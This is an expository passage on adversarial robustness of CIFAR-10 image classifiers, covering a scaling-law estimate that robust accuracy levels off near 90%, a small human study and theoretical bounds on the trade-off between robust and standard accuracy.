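In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) estimated the limit of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for both networks and people. They modelled how a network's robust accuracy grows with its size, the amount of training data and the quality of artificially generated training images. Their formulas predict that it will level off at about 90% for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. They also showed people attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90% too. Some of these images no longer looked like their original class.

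Every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.22 away from any training image with a different label, yet a change of 0.031 can be enough to make a test image look like something else to a person. The measured distances are larger because the dataset does not include these altered images.

The human study was small, and it is evidence about the limit on robust accuracy, not about whether robust and standard accuracy conflict. If people's judgements are close to the Bayes classifier's, then the Bayes classifier is vulnerable on about a tenth of the images at this radius. The two accuracies conflict only if another classifier is more accurate under attack.

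The result also depends on counting the original label as correct. Under the definition of Suggala and colleagues, the 10% would not count as errors.

Chowdhury and Urner proved that every optimal robust classifier has a standard accuracy within a certain distance of the best possible, and that this distance is at most the share of inputs on which an adversary can change the Bayes classifier's answer. If that share were only 10%, the loss would be at most 10 points, which would narrow the range left open by trained models from 25 points to 10. But the attacks in the human study were designed to fool a network and misled people only by accident. An adversary who targeted people directly might change their answers on more than a tenth of the images, which would weaken the bound.
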